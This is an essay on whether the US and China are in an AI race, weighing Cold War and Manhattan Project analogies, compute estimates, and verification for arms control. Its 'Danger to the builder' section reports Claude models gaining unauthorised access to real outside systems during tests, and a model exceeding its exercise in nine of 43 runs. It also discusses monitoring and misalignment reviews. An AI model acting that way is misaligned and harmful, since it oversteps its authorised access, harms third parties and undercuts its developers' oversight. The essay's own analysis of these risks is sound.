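In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke wrote that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They say that most influential policy advisers in China doubt that AGI is near, and that its leaders have not made it a national target. They argue that the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to ask for energy, data and lighter regulation. Elsewhere Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction". Rendall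 and colleagues quote him as saying that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

His argument is strong for the Chinese state but weaker for Chinese companies, some of which had announced AGI as their goal before anyone in Washington worried about them. The evidence has also changed since 2025. The Five-Year Plan now includes general AI, though in cautious terms, and Chinese developers speak openly of self-improving systems.

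The usual reply is that China may be hiding its intentions or may change them. The best precedent for concealment is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which outsiders could not tell from a drug industry for years. A large AI project would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory because it needs hundreds of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but a data centre looks the same from above whatever its owners are training. Aschenbrenner, who made the case for an American superintelligence project, stressed that intentions can change, arguing in 2024 that the contest would look very different once the Communist Party mobilised. Stalin's atomic project was similarly small until August 1945, when the destruction of Hiroshima persuaded him to give it priority over almost everything else.

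China's shortage of chips makes a sudden change of course less dangerous for now. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each worth about three quarters of an H100. If Beijing had seized all of them for one project, it would have had the equivalent of roughly 690,000 H100s, or about three fifths of Colossus 2's computing power. This total leaves out Huawei's older chips, later sales, and Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad. It also does not account for better algorithms or stolen American models, which could make up for some of the difference. Still, the total suggests that Americans would have some time to respond if China changed course, much more than they would have had if Germany had really been ahead in 1942.

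People who call the race a fiction add that believing in it could make it real. The security dilemma worked this way in the Cold War. In October 1961 an American official announced publicly that the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up the difference, and by the end of the decade the Soviets had about as many ICBMs as the Americans. They had other reasons to build them, but the American build-up was a strong one. Rendall and colleagues think that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to if belief in the race spreads. China's clearest response to American pressure so far has been a faster drive to make its own chips, which would also be the first step in a race to AGI.

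### What would tell the views apart

Much of the evidence people cite is consistent with every view of China's aims. A Chinese leader would talk about seizing the high ground whether he wanted superintelligence or better factories, and a chip shortage looks the same either way. Some other developments would be more informative.

If Beijing ordered companies to pool their chips, suddenly bought all the foreign chips it could, or adopted a national plan with a date for AGI, that would be strong evidence that it had joined a race for the most capable models. If it kept spreading chips among many firms and judging officials by how widely people used AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh's view would become more plausible each year. A sudden stop in publishing could also be evidence of a race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on uranium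 fission, guessed that physicists there were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Chinese developers still publish their models and methods. If the best developers all stopped at once, American analysts would have reason to worry, although a company might also stop because it wanted to charge for its work.

It is hardest to find out how Chinese developers use their computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know this without something like the rules that make banks identify their customers. Such rules could show which Chinese firms rent American chips abroad and how many. They would not cover a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, where American analysts would still depend on satellites, spies or inspections agreed with Beijing.

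## How well each analogy fits AI in 2026

A leader unsure whether China is racing still has to decide how far to trust the Manhattan Project or the Cold War as a guide. Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt set out a procedure for such decisions in *Thinking in Time* (1986), based on a course they taught to officials at Harvard.

An official testing a historical analogy can first sort beliefs about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed, then list how the past case resembles and differs from the present one, and only then draw a lesson. The sorting comes first because people often fill gaps in their knowledge with details from the past case without noticing.

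One of the book's examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. Officials knew that a soldier had died at Fort Dix, New Jersey, that about a dozen others had fallen ill, and that the virus resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. They did not know whether it would spread beyond the base. They presumed that it might return in the autumn and be as deadly as the 1918 virus, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic came, and the government stopped after vaccinating more than 40 million people because some had developed a paralysing nerve disease.

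Neustadt and May also suggest testing presumptions by asking what new information would change people's minds. They call this Alexander's question, after Russell Alexander, a public health professor who asked it of his colleagues while advising the government on the vaccine.

As of December 2026, private companies build the leading AI models, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and AI agents have broken into real computer systems during tests. It is unclear how much AI is speeding up AI development, how strong the companies' unreleased models are, and what the Chinese government wants. People who call for a crash programme assume that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and will be able to control what it builds.

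The table compares AI with the five sources.

| | AI in 2026 | Sputnik | Manhattan Project | Cold War | Century of humiliation | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finish line or decisive advantage** | In dispute | Orbit, then the Moon; neither was decisive | A working bomb; a four-year monopoly, but no decisive advantage | None; neither side could win a nuclear war | No finish line, but industrial powers imposed terms on China | None |
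| **Control** | Private companies, with some state supervision | States | One state, through contractors | States | Private factories and traders, with navies behind them | Mostly private firms |
| **Speed of leaks** | Months | No leak needed; an American satellite followed in four months | Four years until the Soviet bomb | Often years, despite spying and smuggling | Ships quickly, the skills to use them over decades | Inventions within years, full use over decades |
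| **Counting and inspection** | Chips and buildings, with effort; models barely | Anyone could track a satellite | Largely hidden until use | Satellites counted missiles; inspectors came later | Warships easy to count, fighting strength hard to judge | Power stations easy to count |
| **Danger to the builder** | Some already; how much is in dispute | Little | Accidents, and a tiny feared risk of igniting the atmosphere | Accidents and retaliation | Little | Shocks and fires |
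| **Trade between rivals** | Large, and both sides use it as leverage | Very little | None with Germany | Very little | Large, and partly forced on China | Large |

The lesson of a historical analogy depends only on the features that produced the outcome, so the number of similarities to AI does not show which analogy is best. AI resembles electricity in having private owners and in the trade between rivals. These similarities do not help a policymaker judge whether a company could lose control of its own AI system, because electrical generators never posed that problem.

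### Is there a finish line?

The race for the most capable models has something like a finish line if AI can take over the research that produces better AI, and if the first country to reach that point then pulls away from the rest. Most of the new evidence from 2026 concerns the first condition.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take, and the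 doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Models did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

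Anthropic estimates that its model, Claude, led about 26 percent of the company's own research and development by August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though Claude did none of it entirely without people. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and had Claude rate how far AI had automated each kind of work. Because Claude was rating its own work, the 26 percent figure may be wrong, but only a large error could explain the whole increase.

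METR also investigated Anthropic, with unusual access to its internal data. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AI's own work probably caused most of the speedup.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, has since called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in the company's recent gains, so its view may be changing.

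These findings can all be true because they measure different things. METR's horizons measure what a model can do in a test, Anthropic's 26 percent is about who leads the work, and DeepMind was judging how fast its models improve. A company can hand much of its research to AI and still gain little speed if experiments have to wait for chips.

OpenAI's evidence is mixed too. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", but expected overall progress to rise by less than its figures on AI use. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal records with projections from METR's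 tests. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the projected length is 33 times that in OpenAI's records and 41 times that in Google's.

That is a good reason not to treat a test score as a measure of research ability. But Naam used little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the other two. Outside the companies, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, but these measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

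Fully automating AI research would still meet only the first condition. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's work on Anthropic makes it much more likely that AI will soon do all AI research. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it. Such a shortage would rule out the most extreme scenarios, but it would favour the United States, which has far more chips.

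US developers have not pulled away, since Chinese developers are still only months behind. A faster pace does make each of those months more valuable. If the pace has doubled, a six-month lead now represents as much progress as a one-year lead did before. That could matter a great deal in cyber operations, but it falls far short of what the US would need to impose terms on a nuclear power.

### Leaks and falling costs

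The Soviet Union took four years to copy the atomic bomb, with the help of several spies, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. Smugglers also get chips into China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia.

Falling costs then make AI that was recently the best available widely affordable. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost fell 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. They warn that benchmark costs are an imperfect guide to real-world costs. Costs fall fastest soon after a new level of performance appears, so a new ability is very expensive only for a short time.

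Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it appears because the leading companies' models are becoming cheaper as well as better. He has a point about customers choosing between products, but a government worried about attackers should find it less reassuring, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

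The newest models are harder to copy because companies keep them in-house for a time before release, so comparisons of public models may understate the American lead. But Hatz describes an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that key ideas would leak fast enough to keep rivals close behind, even with security like that at Los Alamos. That would leave little time for safety research, a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a comfortable lead to make AI safe.

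### What an inspector could see

Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and satellite photographs do not show what a data centre's owner is training.

METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that inspection would be hard even with the developer's help. Anthropic provided data on training and unreleased models and let METR interview its staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. Although METR's staff saw that evidence, a company with this concern would be very unlikely to show it to Chinese inspectors.

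METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. If invited evaluators with extensive data can't be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, two hostile governments will find it very hard to enforce the red line on AI-run research that Hendrycks and Khoja propose.

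Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. These evaluators could develop methods that governments later use in a treaty.

### Danger to the builder

Unlike a bomb in storage, AI agents act, and in 2026 some acted against outsiders while their developers were testing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts. It later scanned about 481 million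 and found no others as serious.

The false instructions partly explain what those models did, but not a separate case that Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. It was running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its general releases.

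AI agents rarely take risky actions in ordinary work, but they do so much of it that the total can still be large. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions in August. That is over 20,000 blocked actions in a month, though many may have been harmless.

None of this was a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk of one from Anthropic's models was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's training or safeguards, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. If they are right, the danger will increase as models improve, and the leading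 country will face it first. The Manhattan Project's scientists worried about igniting the atmosphere, but they didn't have to consider whether a better bomb would be harder to control.

### Entries that informed people would change

Mowshowitz would probably say that the AI race has a finish line and give it a date. He writes that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can fully improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would say there is no finish line. They disagree partly because Mowshowitz gives most weight to evidence from inside AI companies, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at how slowly organisations change.

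People also disagree about who controls AI. An American official who thinks Beijing can take over any Chinese company when it likes might change the entry for China to "the state". Kristy Loke, who stresses how much Beijing relies on the market, would keep the entry as it is. Aschenbrenner would say that private control in the United States is temporary.

An engineer could attribute the four Claude incidents to faulty test equipment and conclude that AI poses little danger to its builder. Rendall and colleagues would count loss of control as a danger to the builder that no earlier arms race had. The British case makes the engineer's reading harder to defend, but it does not show that a model would resist its own developer.

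The choice of rows matters as much as the entries. Xu Chenggang would add a row for courts and property rights, because he thinks China's institutions caused its decline. Someone using the Sputnik analogy might want a row for public alarm, since its lesson is about how a country reacts to a rival's success. The table suits the Manhattan Project and the Cold War best, because their lessons depend most directly on who controls a technology and who can copy it.

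### Revising the lesson of arms control

People who want to manage the AI race usually conclude from the Cold War that two hostile powers can limit a dangerous technology if each can check on the other and would suffer if the limits failed.

Part of the lesson still applies. The United States and the Soviet Union only needed to see that both gained from limits, even if they didn't trust each other, and the same could be true of the United States and China. Private ownership makes an agreement more complicated because each government would have to make its companies comply, but both already restrict which chips companies may sell or buy. Some people in the industry also want limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in November that AI could greatly speed up its own development as early as 2027 and that monitoring might not keep up. He called for AI companies to set joint limits,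 according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

The arms control practice of limiting the number of weapons fits AI only in part. A limit on missiles stayed meaningful for years because a missile in 1980 did roughly what it had done in 1972. A limit on chips would loosen quickly. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given AI performance falls six times faster than the cost of computing, which means that much of the saving must come from something other than cheaper chips, such as better models and software. The same number of chips can therefore do more each year, and governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

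They would also have much less time. The talks that produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted two and a half years. If METR's trend continued for that long, the length of tasks AI could do would grow about 300-fold.

The part about retaliation fits worst, because the loser of a race for a decisive advantage may be unable to punish cheating. If AI brings no such advantage, China can punish cheating by withholding rare earths, and the United States can do so by withholding chips. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly lacked this milder form of punishment through trade.

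AI could endanger the country that builds it, which also gives the United States and China a reason to cooperate that does not depend on punishment. A Chinese accident could harm Americans, so Washington would benefit if Chinese developers had better safeguards, and Beijing has the same interest in American ones. The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's research on American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China over nuclear safety. Ding found that complex safety technologies were hard to share without close technical work and considerable trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Sharing accident reports would be easier than sharing methods for controlling advanced models.

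The revised lesson is that two hostile governments can probably limit AI without trusting each other, but only where they can see what they are limiting. They could begin with incident reports and the largest data centres, and would have to update any limit often. The Cold War gives them no reason to expect they could verify a ban on a particular kind of research inside a laboratory.

Alexander's question has two fairly clear answers here. If a developer matched the best models with a few thousand ordinary chips, counting data centres would be nearly useless and the case for a treaty would weaken considerably. If engineers found a way to prove what a data centre was training without revealing how, roughly the role the neutron detector played in the INF Treaty, governments could limit dangerous training directly.
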